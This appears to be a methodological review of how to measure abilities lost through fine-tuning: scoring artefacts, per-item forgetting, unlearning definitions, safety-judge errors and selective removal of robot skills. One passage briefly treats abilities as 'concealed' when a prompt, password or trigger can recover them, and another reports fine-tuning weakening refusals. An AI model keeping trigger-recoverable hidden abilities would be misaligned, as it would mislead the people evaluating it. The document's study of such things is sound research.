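# Measuring what fine-tuning removes from a language model: suppressed abilities, collateral damage and claims of reallocated capacity

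## What it means to say that fine-tuning removed an ability

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model to a task. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns from an enormous body of text to predict which fragment comes next. This initial training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers then train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers, or dangerous requests with polite refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" both for adapting a model to a specific task and for making it more useful in general.

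Ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model's existing abilities depend on, so training that improves one ability can weaken another. Sometimes the developer wants this loss, as when training is meant to stop a model from giving instructions for making weapons, but often it is unintended. People loosely say that the model "forgot" something, "unlearned" it, "traded it away" or "made room". These phrases mean different things, but one set of test results can be compatible with all of them.

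### Abilities and scores

The base model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning, and the tuned model is the same model afterwards. Saying that the tuned model lacks an ability requires some idea of what it means to have one. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model is able to do something when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried", a word they put in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. Their running example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he has not lost the ability. For a language model, the lighting corresponds to the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks the output words, among other things. Conversely, a man who has memorised the labels of the test vases will score perfectly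 even if he knows nothing about forgeries.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Its score is evidence about an ability, but the score also depends on the prompt and the marking rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an ability as a construct, a social science term for a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. This applies to a drop in score as much as to a surprisingly high score, which is when researchers usually remember it.

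*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more formal criterion. An ability is present if the model's performance, averaged over many relevant questions and many ways of phrasing them, is well above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. By this criterion, failure under one prompt does not establish a loss. The paper calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal signals while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. The result still depends on which prompts the tester includes, since a wider search can show that an apparently absent ability is latent.

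In a round of fine-tuning, an ability can have one of three roles. The target ability is the one the training should improve. The suppressed ability is the one the developer lowers on purpose, or the one whose loss supposedly makes the target gain possible. A protected ability is one that should stay as good as it was. Collateral damage is any loss the developer did not intend, whether in a protected ability or in one that nobody listed. Abro and Tahir (2026) point out in *Spectral Unforgetting* that the usual fine-tuning objective has no term for preserving unrelated abilities. If the training examples are all mathematics, the objective depends only on how well the model does mathematics.

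### Six scores

In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes a model on mathematical word problems and tests three abilities before and after, scoring each by the percentage of correct answers.

| Ability | Role | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Answering trivia questions | Suppressed | 70 | 30 |
| Solving word problems | Target | 40 | 60 |
| Reading comprehension | Protected | 65 | 64 |

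The developer announces that the model gave up trivia to make room for mathematics. Outsiders see the six scores and the announcement, but don't know what was in the training examples. The one-point fall in reading could be due to chance, which can move a score near 65 by a point or two on a test of 1,000 questions. The 40-point fall in trivia and the 20-point gain in mathematics are too large to be due to chance, and there are at least five possible explanations for them.

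### Five accounts of the same scores

The least interesting explanation for a lower trivia score after fine-tuning is a scoring artefact. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on mathematics examples that all show several lines of working before the answer. Asked which river runs through Vienna, the tuned model now writes three sentences about Austrian geography and ends with the Danube. The marking program accepts only the single word "Danube", so it records a failure, even though the model has lost no trivia. The gain in mathematics may also be partly an artefact, if the base model often found the right number but put it where the marking program did not check.

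Suppression changes what the model does: the facts are still in the weights, but the model no longer produces them, perhaps because the training examples included refusals of general-knowledge questions or because the model now treats every question as a word problem. Erasure removes whatever the ability depended on. *SoK* (2025), a survey of machine unlearning (the attempt to make a trained model lose particular data or knowledge), sorts methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression. A method that aims at removal can still end up only suppressing the ability.

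Researchers define erasure differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it without any change to the weights, and as erased otherwise, even if a little retraining would bring some of it back. The definition above is stricter. It does not count an ability as erased if brief retraining restores far more of it than that retraining could have taught from scratch, because something the ability depended on was still there. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", sets a still stricter standard, under which a model has unlearned some data only if it is approximately equivalent to a model retrained without that data. If the texts that taught the base model its trivia also helped it learn to read, a model that has unlearned them should lose some reading comprehension too. A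 technique that removes the trivia but keeps the reading score at 64 may be a useful way to edit the model, but it would not be unlearning in this sense.

Trivia may also have fallen because of unrelated damage from a large weight change. Abro and Tahir model the difference between the tuned and base models' weights as the sum of a structured part, which improves the target task, and a noisy residue, which accumulates over many small training steps and which nothing in the training objective removes. If this is right, the structured part raised mathematics to 60 while the residue corrupted weights that trivia relied on. The drop in trivia would then have contributed nothing to the gain in mathematics, and gentler training might have produced a model with 70 on trivia and 60 on mathematics. The steady reading score is only weak evidence against very broad damage, because scattered facts may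 be more fragile than a skill that the model uses on almost every text.

In the last two accounts, the gain depends on the loss. Interference occurs when the computation behind one ability worsens the output of another. Suppose the base model could already do most of the arithmetic, but a word problem that resembled a familiar one triggered recall, and the model gave the remembered answer instead of the calculated one. Fine-tuning that weakened the recall used for trivia would then improve mathematics by letting the model give the calculated answer. This could happen even in a model with plenty of unused capacity.

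*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) gives interference a more statistical meaning. It treats the correctness of an answer as depending on a sum of contributions, one from each ability and one from each pair of abilities trained jointly, and counts a negative contribution from a pair as interference. This is a reasonable way to detect that two abilities do badly together, but it doesn't show why, since a shortage of capacity could also make a pair's contribution negative. The narrower meaning is more useful for explaining the six scores.

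Finally, the developer's announcement claims capacity reallocation. Capacity is the limit on how much a model of a given size can store or compute at once. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, put the storage limit of modern language models at typically 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 250 to 500 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. If the base model was close to its limit, new mathematical procedures had to displace something, and the resources that once held the names of rivers are now used for word problems. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) describes freed capacity for acquiring new knowledge efficiently as a likely benefit of unlearning. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) cites two reasons for letting models forget, limited capacity and conflicts between pieces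 of knowledge. The two often appear together, but conflict is closer to interference, and finding it does not indicate that the model was full.

The five accounts can also combine. Of the 40 lost points, ten might come from the marking program, 25 from suppression and five from damage. Some accounts also answer different questions. Suppression describes the state of trivia after the training, while removed interference describes how losing trivia affected mathematics, so a developer could remove interference by suppressing trivia. Reallocated storage is harder to combine with suppression. If a well-chosen prompt brings trivia back to 70, the facts were still stored in the weights, and their space was never freed. Suppression could instead free the other kind of capacity, which limits how much the model can compute at once, because a suppressed ability no longer takes up part of the model's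 computation while it answers.

### Sacrifice and reallocation

Someone sacrifices an ability if they pursue another, accept the loss of the first, and get both the gain and the loss. If the scores are sound, the invented developer sacrificed trivia, whether the cause was suppression, damage, interference or a lack of room, and even if the sacrifice was pointless.

Reallocation requires two further things. The first is that the gain would have been smaller if the model had kept the suppressed ability. Let *K* be the mathematics score that the same fine-tuning would have reached with trivia still at 70. Reallocation therefore requires *K* to be below 60. If *K* is 52, for example, 8 of the 20 points gained depended on the loss of trivia, whereas if *K* is 60, none of them did.

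*K* can't be calculated from the six scores. Measuring it requires training another model in a way that preserves trivia, and the method used to preserve it can itself lower the mathematics score. Mixing trivia questions into the training leaves fewer steps for mathematics, unless the whole run is longer. A penalty that keeps the weights near their old values limits every change to the model, including improvement in mathematics. A result of 52 might therefore be due to the method rather than any shortage of capacity.

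The second requirement is a mechanism by which resources that used to serve trivia now serve mathematics. The counterfactual alone is not enough, because removed interference also implies that *K* is below 60. In their pure forms, the capacity and interference accounts make different predictions. If trivia was interfering with mathematics, silencing it should improve mathematics at once, with no further training. If trivia was taking up storage, silencing it does nothing by itself, and mathematics improves only when training puts the freed weights to use. In a larger model with room to spare, the benefit of losing trivia should also shrink towards nothing if the cause was capacity, but it may persist if the cause was interference.

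### Which measurement separates which accounts

It makes sense to check the marking first, because if trivia performance never declined, there is no loss to explain. Several tests then compare the tuned model with deliberately altered versions of it. A sham intervention, such as a random change to the weights of the same overall size, disturbs the model as much as the real one did but does not remove the ability in question. A restoration test tries to bring the lost ability back by prompting or brief retraining, to see whether it was erased. An add-back test returns the ability, or part of the original weights, to see whether the target gain survives. For protected abilities, the developer can set a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss, before testing begins.

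| Measurement | What it separates | Telling result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mark trivia again, with several prompts and answer formats | A scoring artefact from a real loss | Trivia returns to about 70 |
| Compare with a sham intervention | Unrelated damage from a loss specific to trivia | Trivia falls just as far under the sham |
| Test protected abilities against a non-inferiority margin | A confined loss from wider collateral damage | Reading stays within the margin, allowing for chance |
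| Restoration test | Suppression from erasure | A prompt alone recovers trivia |
| Add-back test | A gain that needed the loss from one that did not | Mathematics stays at 60 with trivia back at 70 |
| Repeat the fine-tuning in models with more and less spare capacity | Reallocation from removed interference | Keeping trivia costs mathematics only where capacity is short |
| Delete trivia before the mathematics training, with a sham deletion for comparison | A benefit of losing trivia from a benefit of any disturbance | Mathematics improves more after the real deletion |

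## Scoring a loss without mistaking a change of format for a lost ability

In a fair before-and-after test, only the weights differ. The base model and the tuned model get the same prompts and the same limit on response length, and the same answer parser extracts the final answer from each response for marking. Small mistakes in any part of this setup are easy to make and can change a score by more than the fine-tuning did.

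### Keeping the test the same

Using the same prompt for both models is not always practical. A model that has only had its initial training may not answer a bare question in a usable form, so testers usually show it a few solved examples first. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) did this for such models, but gave models already trained to follow instructions only the question and a request to reason step by step. Each model got a prompt that suited it, but part of any change in score may come from the difference in prompts. Testing both models with both prompts would show how large that part is.

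The length limit matters most for models that reason in writing before they answer. Testers set it in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to do their written reasoning in Greek. One base model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 20.8 out of 100 with a limit of 1,536 tokens and 77.2 with a limit of 4,096, because at the lower limit it gave no final answer on 670 of 1,000 questions. Compared with the lower score, a tuned model that had learned only to write less would seem greatly improved. Giving both models the same limit is still not quite fair, because Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, which leaves less room for a model that reasons in Greek.

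Their first parser had a worse fault. The prompts asked for a last line stating the chosen letter, but the parser scanned the whole response and took the last option it found. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the parser scored a letter from the explanation instead. On one test this favoured the tuned model, which wrote shorter responses, by 29.8 points. A smaller bug affected numbers. Greek writes 17,500 as 17.500, which the parser read as 17.5. As a result, five of the tuned Qwen model's 1,100 mathematics answers were marked wrong even though they were correct and in normal Greek notation. A parser should look for the requested line first and record how often that line is missing.

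The last precaution is to repeat the training with several random seeds. A seed fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual error bar, which allows for the limited number of questions, was about 3.4 points either way, less than half the range between the runs. They estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per configuration, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Three runs of one model are weak evidence for such estimates, and the variation may be smaller elsewhere. Still, most reported losses of a few points come from a single training run.

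### Counting the items that changed

Comparing the average accuracy of the base and tuned models can hide forgetting, because a newly learned fact cancels out a forgotten one. Harmon and colleagues instead compare the two models question by question. They define forgetting, *F*, as the share of all items that the base model gets right and the tuned model gets wrong, and "backward transfer", *BT*, as the share that goes from wrong to right. The change in average accuracy is *BT* minus *F*, so it is zero whenever the two are equal, however large they are.

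Suppose both models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, with these results:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model right | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| Base model wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models score 70%, yet 240 answers changed between right and wrong. *F* and *BT* are both 12%.

Some of those changes are luck. If the base model guessed an answer correctly and the tuned model guessed again and missed, nothing was forgotten. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the *k* options. Random picking produces *k* − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so a model with accuracy *a* has lucky answers on a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the items. In the example, 300 wrong answers imply 100 lucky ones, and the model really knew 600. The forgetting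 expected from chance is the base model's lucky share multiplied by the tuned model's error rate:

*F*(chance) = (1 − *a*(base))/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*(tuned)) = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

Subtracting this from 12% leaves 9%, or 90 items, and the correction to *BT* is the same here. If the result is negative, the method sets it to zero. (The paper also works a case in which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. It gives the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

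The multiplication is valid only if the tuned model is equally likely to get an item wrong whether the base model knew the answer or guessed it correctly. This is doubtful, because the tuned model probably has to guess on the same questions as the base model. If both models knew the same 600 answers and guessed afresh on the other 400, then 75 of the 100 lucky answers would turn wrong by chance, not 30. But models often favour the same option each time, which makes lucky answers more stable than fresh guesses. Where a model picks its words partly at random, a more direct check is to run the base model twice with different seeds and count how many answers change.

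### Where nearly 30 model pairs lost answers

Harmon and colleagues applied these counts to nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after some stage of training. They took questions from 12 public benchmarks and divided them into about 100 subjects. Each answer could use up to 32,768 tokens. They called corrected forgetting low if it affected less than 10% of items, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

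| Training stage | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in all categories, and greater in the mathematics models | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and high in culture | Moderate to high, mostly in mathematics and logic |
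| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low, except where the model must produce its own answer to a mathematics problem |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. Overall, models forgot much less than earlier work on training them on one task after another had suggested. No single factor explained the results in the last row.

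The raw responses suggest that some of the worst losses may partly reflect changes in how the models respond. Models trained on a narrow set of programming problems (the OpenCodeReasoner family) showed consistently high forgetting, but when the options were numbers, they often gave the number instead of the option's letter. Other code models put their answers inside Python programs. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the exception to the mostly low forgetting in the third row, followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Harmon and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge the answers, and they warn that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has. The same caution applies to the gains, many of which they attribute to better instruction following. The losses in culture and knowledge recur across model families, which makes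 them better candidates for real forgetting, although the difference in prompts affects some of those pairs too.

### The commonsense loss in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. On multiple-choice questions testing common sense, all 12 of the tuned models they checked scored 3.0 points below the base model. Such a consistent deficit is unlikely to be noise, but all 12 comparisons asked the questions in the same way, so repeating them could not reveal a fault in that method.

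The control repeated the same 300 questions with a prompt that allowed only a letter as the reply, leaving the weights and answer options unchanged. If fine-tuning had removed the knowledge needed to answer, the tuned models should have scored below the untuned ones with this prompt too, but they scored 1.7 points higher. The deficit appeared only when the models reasoned at length, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew the claim that commonsense ability had been lost.

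The 1.7-point difference is too small to be evidence of a gain, since chance alone can move a score on 300 questions by more than that. Despite the control, the original deficit is still real for anyone who needs the model to reason in writing. The control also does not suit subjects such as logic, where the letter-only prompt reduced the base model to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, presumably because the model needed to write out the steps. Since the base model fails at logic questions in this format, the format cannot show what the tuned model has lost on them.

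A less drastic check is to keep the long format and count only responses that contain the requested answer line. The released Greek version of Qwen3.6 scored 83.3 in mathematics against the base model's 92.9, and 75.8 in common sense against 82.4. Among responses with the answer line, the mathematics scores were 95.8 and 96.0, so that loss almost disappeared. The gap in common sense shrank from 6.6 points to 4.0. However, the two models omitted the line on different questions, so these scores cover different sets of questions. Comparing only the questions on which both models gave the line would be cleaner.

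OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B is a harder case. After tuning, its average on nine Greek benchmarks of general ability fell from 61.2 to 53.9, a loss of 7.3 points. The tuned model also left out the requested answer line on 70% of questions in a separate reasoning test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then added a 2% dose of short examples to the training mix, all ending with a properly stated answer. The average rose to 58.0, recovering 4.1 of the 7.3 points. They attribute the recovered part of the loss to how the model ends its answers. The recovery shows that Greek reasoning training need not lower the average by the full 7.3 points. Their explanation is less certain, because the nine benchmarks are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The model writes no answer, so a missing answer line cannot lower the score directly. The extra examples may have changed how the model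 treats multiple-choice questions in general.

The remaining 3.2-point loss is an average of large changes in both directions. On the Greek version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the repaired model still scored 10.1 points below its base, while on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, it scored 9.2 points above. If any of the loss is forgetting, it is more likely a loss of factual knowledge than a general decline of 3.2 points.

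### A model that gained on ageing and lost arithmetic

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, with a version that other researchers had tuned on the biology of ageing. In the target test, the model must use health survey records to identify a participant's age band, pick the older of two participants, or predict whether someone survived the next ten years. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems.

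| Test | Base model | Tuned model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ageing tasks | 0.217 | 0.631 | +0.414 (+0.395 to +0.433) |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.384 | 0.220 | −0.164 (−0.203 to −0.125) |
| GSM8K | 0.700 | 0.066 | −0.634 (−0.677 to −0.590) |

The large gain on the target and the collapse elsewhere look like a trade-off. Two further measurements help to interpret this result.

The first is the share of unparsed answers. The scorer counts a response as wrong if it can't read an answer from it, even though the response may contain the right one. Xu and Chen split any difference in score between two sets of responses exactly into three contributions: from questions that only the second set answers readably, from questions that both do, and from questions that only the first does. They used this to compare settings of a single model. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, gained 10.8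 points on GSM8K when they turned off its written reasoning, which a limit of 512 tokens had been cutting short. Newly readable answers contributed 19.7 points, and answers that had become unreadable contributed −5.3. Questions with readable answers both times contributed −3.6, so the model did slightly worse on those questions despite its higher score. The same arithmetic works equally well for comparing a base model with a tuned one.

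Unreadable answers probably don't explain the arithmetic collapse. In a related setting, with written reasoning switched on and a 512-token limit, the scorer could parse 99.2% of the tuned model's GSM8K answers. The format may still have changed in a subtler way. The ageing tasks call for a brief choice, so a model tuned on them might state a wrong number immediately where it used to write out the calculation. If a prompt brought the calculation back, that would be evidence that the tuning had not erased the ability.

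The second measurement is the score from answering every question with whichever reply is most often right. On the ageing tasks, this constant answer scores 0.539. The base model scored 0.217, so a constant answer could account for 32 points of the tuned model's 41-point gain. The tuned model beat the constant answer on all three tasks, so it did learn something beyond the most common answers, but its lead was only about nine points.

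Xu and Chen found a more deceptive case in Qwen3-14B, a larger general model. It scored 0.203 on the ageing tasks, with readable answers to only 56% of the questions. An automatic search for better prompts raised the score to 0.540 and 0.545 in two runs and made nearly all the answers readable. Neither score was detectably better than the constant-answer baseline, so the improvement does not show that the prompts brought out hidden knowledge. On the survival task, the model now answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time, and always answering "Yes" would have been right 84% of the time. When a prompt appears to restore a lost ability, the new score also needs to be compared with that of a constant answer.

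Even with sound scores, Xu and Chen attribute the differences in the table only to the fine-tuning as a whole. The two models differ in every weight, in their training data and in the output layer, which turns internal signals into words. The tuned model stores a separate matrix for that layer. The gain on ageing is consistent with practice on the same task formats using other years of the survey, but the comparison does not isolate that cause or show general knowledge of ageing. No one repeated the fine-tuning while preserving the model's arithmetic, so the scores can't show whether the gain required the loss in arithmetic. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

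### Four training runs, one clear loss

Intervals are more useful when several runs are scored on the same test. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports four versions of a mathematics training experiment, scored on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Three used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, in this case giving correct answers. The fourth used distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's outputs. All scores are for the mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

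| Model | AIME score | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14B base model | 0.458 | ±0.025 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning on all weights | 0.222 | ±0.033 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.467 | ±0.025 |
| 14B, distillation | 0.475 | ±0.062 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.525 | ±0.025 |

Only the run that updated all the weights scored below the base model by more than the uncertainty intervals can explain. The other two 14B runs are indistinguishable from the base model. The last run started from a larger model, so its higher score does not show an improvement.

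Verma concludes that training all the weights erased the model's ability to reason in writing, because it changed the input and output layers that LoRA leaves alone. The loss looks real, although the intervals come from three or four repeated tests of each model rather than repeated training. The fall of 23.6 points is three times the range that Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw between seeds, though they used a different model and test. Verma's explanation is weaker because, as he acknowledges, the runs differ in more than one respect. The 14B LoRA model also had 100 training steps, while the model that regressed had 200. The scores can't show that the ability was erased. Verma notes that the same model can look fine when it answers directly and worse when it reasons first, so each score needs to be reported with the mode used.

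### Safety scores of models that no longer write sentences

Scoring is harder still when there is no correct answer. To measure safety, testers usually send a model harmful requests and have another model judge the replies. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data contains nothing harmful, so a worse safety score could reflect collateral damage. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in the scores after changes to the fine-tuning set-up that should have made little difference.

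In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found one way such scores mislead. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. One dataset, ARC, contains multiple-choice school science questions, with single letters as the training answers. After training on ARC, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-4B improved from 78.2% to 86.9% on the science questions. The share of its replies to the unsafe requests that the judge, Llama Guard 3, classified as harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

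Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies from one version of the model tuned on ARC, a set of school science questions, and found that most were incoherent single characters. The judge had labelled many of these unsafe, although a single character contains no harmful instructions. In their view, the judge had misclassified a loss of capability as a loss of safety, so its labels did not show that training on school science had made the model dangerous.

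The model had lost the ability to write a coherent reply outside its new task, but the accuracy score alone would not have revealed this, since it went up. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model. For Qwen-4B, the versions with higher perplexity also tended to get higher harmfulness scores. Perplexity is a crude check, and reading a sample of replies is better where there is time. Conversely, lost knowledge can look like improved safety. A model that has forgotten its chemistry will give fewer dangerous answers to chemistry questions, even if it is no more likely to refuse them.

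Even when replies are coherent, the measured change in safety can depend on the requests and the judge. After training on arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than its base model on one set of unsafe requests and more harmful on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared Llama Guard with a judge that checks only whether the model complied. As the smallest model was tuned on general instructions, the two judges' results often differed on whether safety was improving or worsening.

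## Telling deliberate removal from collateral damage

A model whose developer has suppressed its ability to answer trivia questions and a model that can no longer write a sentence will both score zero on a trivia test. To tell deliberate removal from general damage, researchers also need to test the abilities that the change was supposed to leave alone.

### Removing each ability in turn

The most informative design is a target-and-control matrix. Researchers start from one model, make a separate edited copy for each ability they want to remove, and score every copy on every ability. Each row is an edited copy and each column is an ability. The diagonal holds each copy's score on the ability it was edited to suppress, which removal researchers call the target. The other abilities in the row are the controls.

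In this invented example, the unedited model scores 80% on all four abilities:

| Ability removed | Trivia | Arithmetic | Translation | Reading | Mean control loss | Worst control loss | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivia | **10** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Arithmetic | 78 | **75** | 79 | 77 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Translation | 80 | 80 | **10** | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Reading | 5 | 0 | 4 | **0** | 77 | 80 | 3 |

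A control's loss is its score in the unedited model minus its score after the edit. The mean control loss averages these losses over a row, and the worst control loss is the largest of them. Selectivity is the loss in the suppressed ability minus the mean control loss. If *b*(*j*) is the score of ability *j* before any edit and *e*(*i*, *j*) is its score after the removal of ability *i*, then

selectivity(*i*) = [*b*(*i*) − *e*(*i*, *i*)] − average over the controls *j* of [*b*(*j*) − *e*(*i*, *j*)]

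Removing trivia and removing translation have the same mean control loss and the same selectivity. But removing trivia lowered every control score by 20 points, while removing translation left two controls unchanged and severely damaged reading. Only the worst control loss distinguishes the two edits. Adding controls makes the mean even less sensitive to damage in any one of them. If one of nine controls falls from 80 to 0 and the rest hold steady, the mean control loss is under nine points.

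Selectivity also doesn't measure the size of an edit's effect. It is 3 for both the arithmetic edit, which did almost nothing, and the reading edit, which destroyed the model.

If the scores in a column fall in every row, that ability is fragile, so its low score on the diagonal is weak evidence that the edit changed anything specific to that ability.

### Ten skills of a simulated robot

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) filled in such a matrix for a policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The policy had learned ten tabletop skills, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl on the stove. Robot control is a demanding test of side effects because a slightly wrong movement changes the next camera image, and the errors can build up until the attempt fails.

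Their main removal method was task-vector negation. They trained a separate copy of a base model on a single skill and subtracted the base model's weights from the copy's. The result is the skill's task vector, the weight change that its training produced. They then subtracted this vector from the ten-skill policy:

edited weights = policy weights − *α* × task vector

The number *α* sets the strength of the edit. With *α* = 1 and 20 attempts per cell, five skills fell to a success rate of 15% or less, while their controls kept 44% to 65% of their original success on average. Two more skills fell to zero, but so did all their controls. The edit did not remove the other three skills, which still had success rates of 100%, 100% and 30%.

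The averages make the five successful edits look more selective than they were, because each edit left at least one control with 5% or less of its original success. For the skills that resisted removal, average control retention was 44%, 10% and 37% by Wang and colleagues' own selectivity figures, although they describe these controls as staying high. Subtracting the vector for turning on the stove left that skill perfect and lowered success on the other nine by an average of 61 points.

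An earlier matrix of four skills shows why it helps to read down the columns. Subtracting any of the four vectors cut the success rate for opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside from 95% to zero, so the zero on the diagonal is weak evidence about that skill's own vector. The success rate for putting the bowl on the stove never fell below 90%.

They also used five methods to remove one skill, opening the middle drawer, and scored the same nine controls each time. Gradient ascent trains the policy to do worse on the unwanted skill. NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference do the same but also train on the skills to keep.

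| Method | Drawer successes | Mean control success | Worst control success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No removal | 20 of 20 | 93.3% | 85% |
| Task-vector negation | 0 of 20 | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 of 20 | 0.0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0 of 20 | 66.1% | 0% |
| Gradient-Difference | 0 of 20 | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the drawer skill | 0 of 20 | 95.6% | 85% |

All five methods reduced success on the drawer task to 0 of 20, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. Gradient ascent did so by destroying the policy. Gradient-Difference had a much higher mean score on the control tasks than task-vector negation, but the two methods had the same lowest score.

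The policy in the last row never learned to open the drawer, but it performed the other nine skills about as well as the original, so those skills did not need the drawer skill. The damage in the other rows therefore came from how the methods removed that skill. One skill and one training run per method are too few to rank the methods in general.

### Raising the dose

A dose-response curve repeats an edit at several strengths. If the edit is selective, there should be a range of strengths at which the suppressed ability has gone and the controls remain. Wang and colleagues measured such curves for four skills, with the other three as controls. Two of them show the contrast (success rates in per cent):

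| Strength *α* | Drawer, when removing it | Its controls | Bowl on stove, when removing it | Its controls |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 60 | 83 | 95 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 75 | not measured | not measured |
| 1.0 | 0 | 38 | 100 | 15 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting *α* = 0.7 gives a fairly selective edit for the drawer, but no measured strength gives one for the bowl. At 1.1, all three controls had failed completely, while the robot still put the bowl on the stove every time. The bowl skill reached zero only at 1.5, where everything else had failed too. A researcher who tested only the bowl, and only at 1.5, would report a successful removal.

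The strength of an edit can matter as much as the method. For each of the five skills they could suppress, Wang and colleagues used the smallest tested strength that reduced its success to zero, then tested the edited policy from 20 new starting positions. Each skill still failed from all 20, while the controls for the five skills kept 78%, 65%, 65%, 48% and 4% of their original success.

The 4% is for putting the cream cheese in the bowl. With *α* = 1, the robot still did this in 15% of attempts, and the controls kept 64% of their success. The rule required zero successes, so *α* was raised to 1.25, which apparently also eliminated nearly all success on the controls. The starting positions changed too, but that probably explains little, since control retention was almost the same as before for the three skills whose *α* didn't change.

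A subtraction strength that works for one training run may not work for another. Wang and colleagues produced the drawer vector again in two more training runs, and subtracting it at *α* = 1 left the drawer skill at 70% for one run and 5% for the other.

For methods that train a behaviour away, the number of training steps is the dose. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) trained four language models, each with about 12 billion parameters, to stop presenting two geopolitical disinformation narratives as credible explanations. They saved each model every 10 steps, up to step 260. Their evaluation protocol, LENS, uses prompts that ask about a narrative directly, attribute it to unnamed commentators, or set it beside a competing explanation. The useful versions came from the middle of training. Earlier versions often still reproduced the narrative, and later ones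 could stop mainly because their answers had become repetitive, broken or empty.

To find them, Makovska and Fletcher score each saved version by

suppression-collapse efficiency = *s* × (1 − *g*)²

Here *s* is the share of the original reproductions that disappeared, and *g* is the share of all answers that are unusable after training. In the worked example, a model reproduces a narrative in 40 of 50 answers before training. After training, 10 usable answers still reproduce it and 5 answers are unusable. So *s* is 30/40 = 0.75, *g* is 5/50 = 0.1, and the score is 0.75 × 0.9² ≈ 0.61. A model that never reproduces the narrative but gives unusable answers half the time scores only 0.25. Squaring 1 − *g* is a judgement about how much unusable answers matter, and a different exponent could favour a different version of the model.

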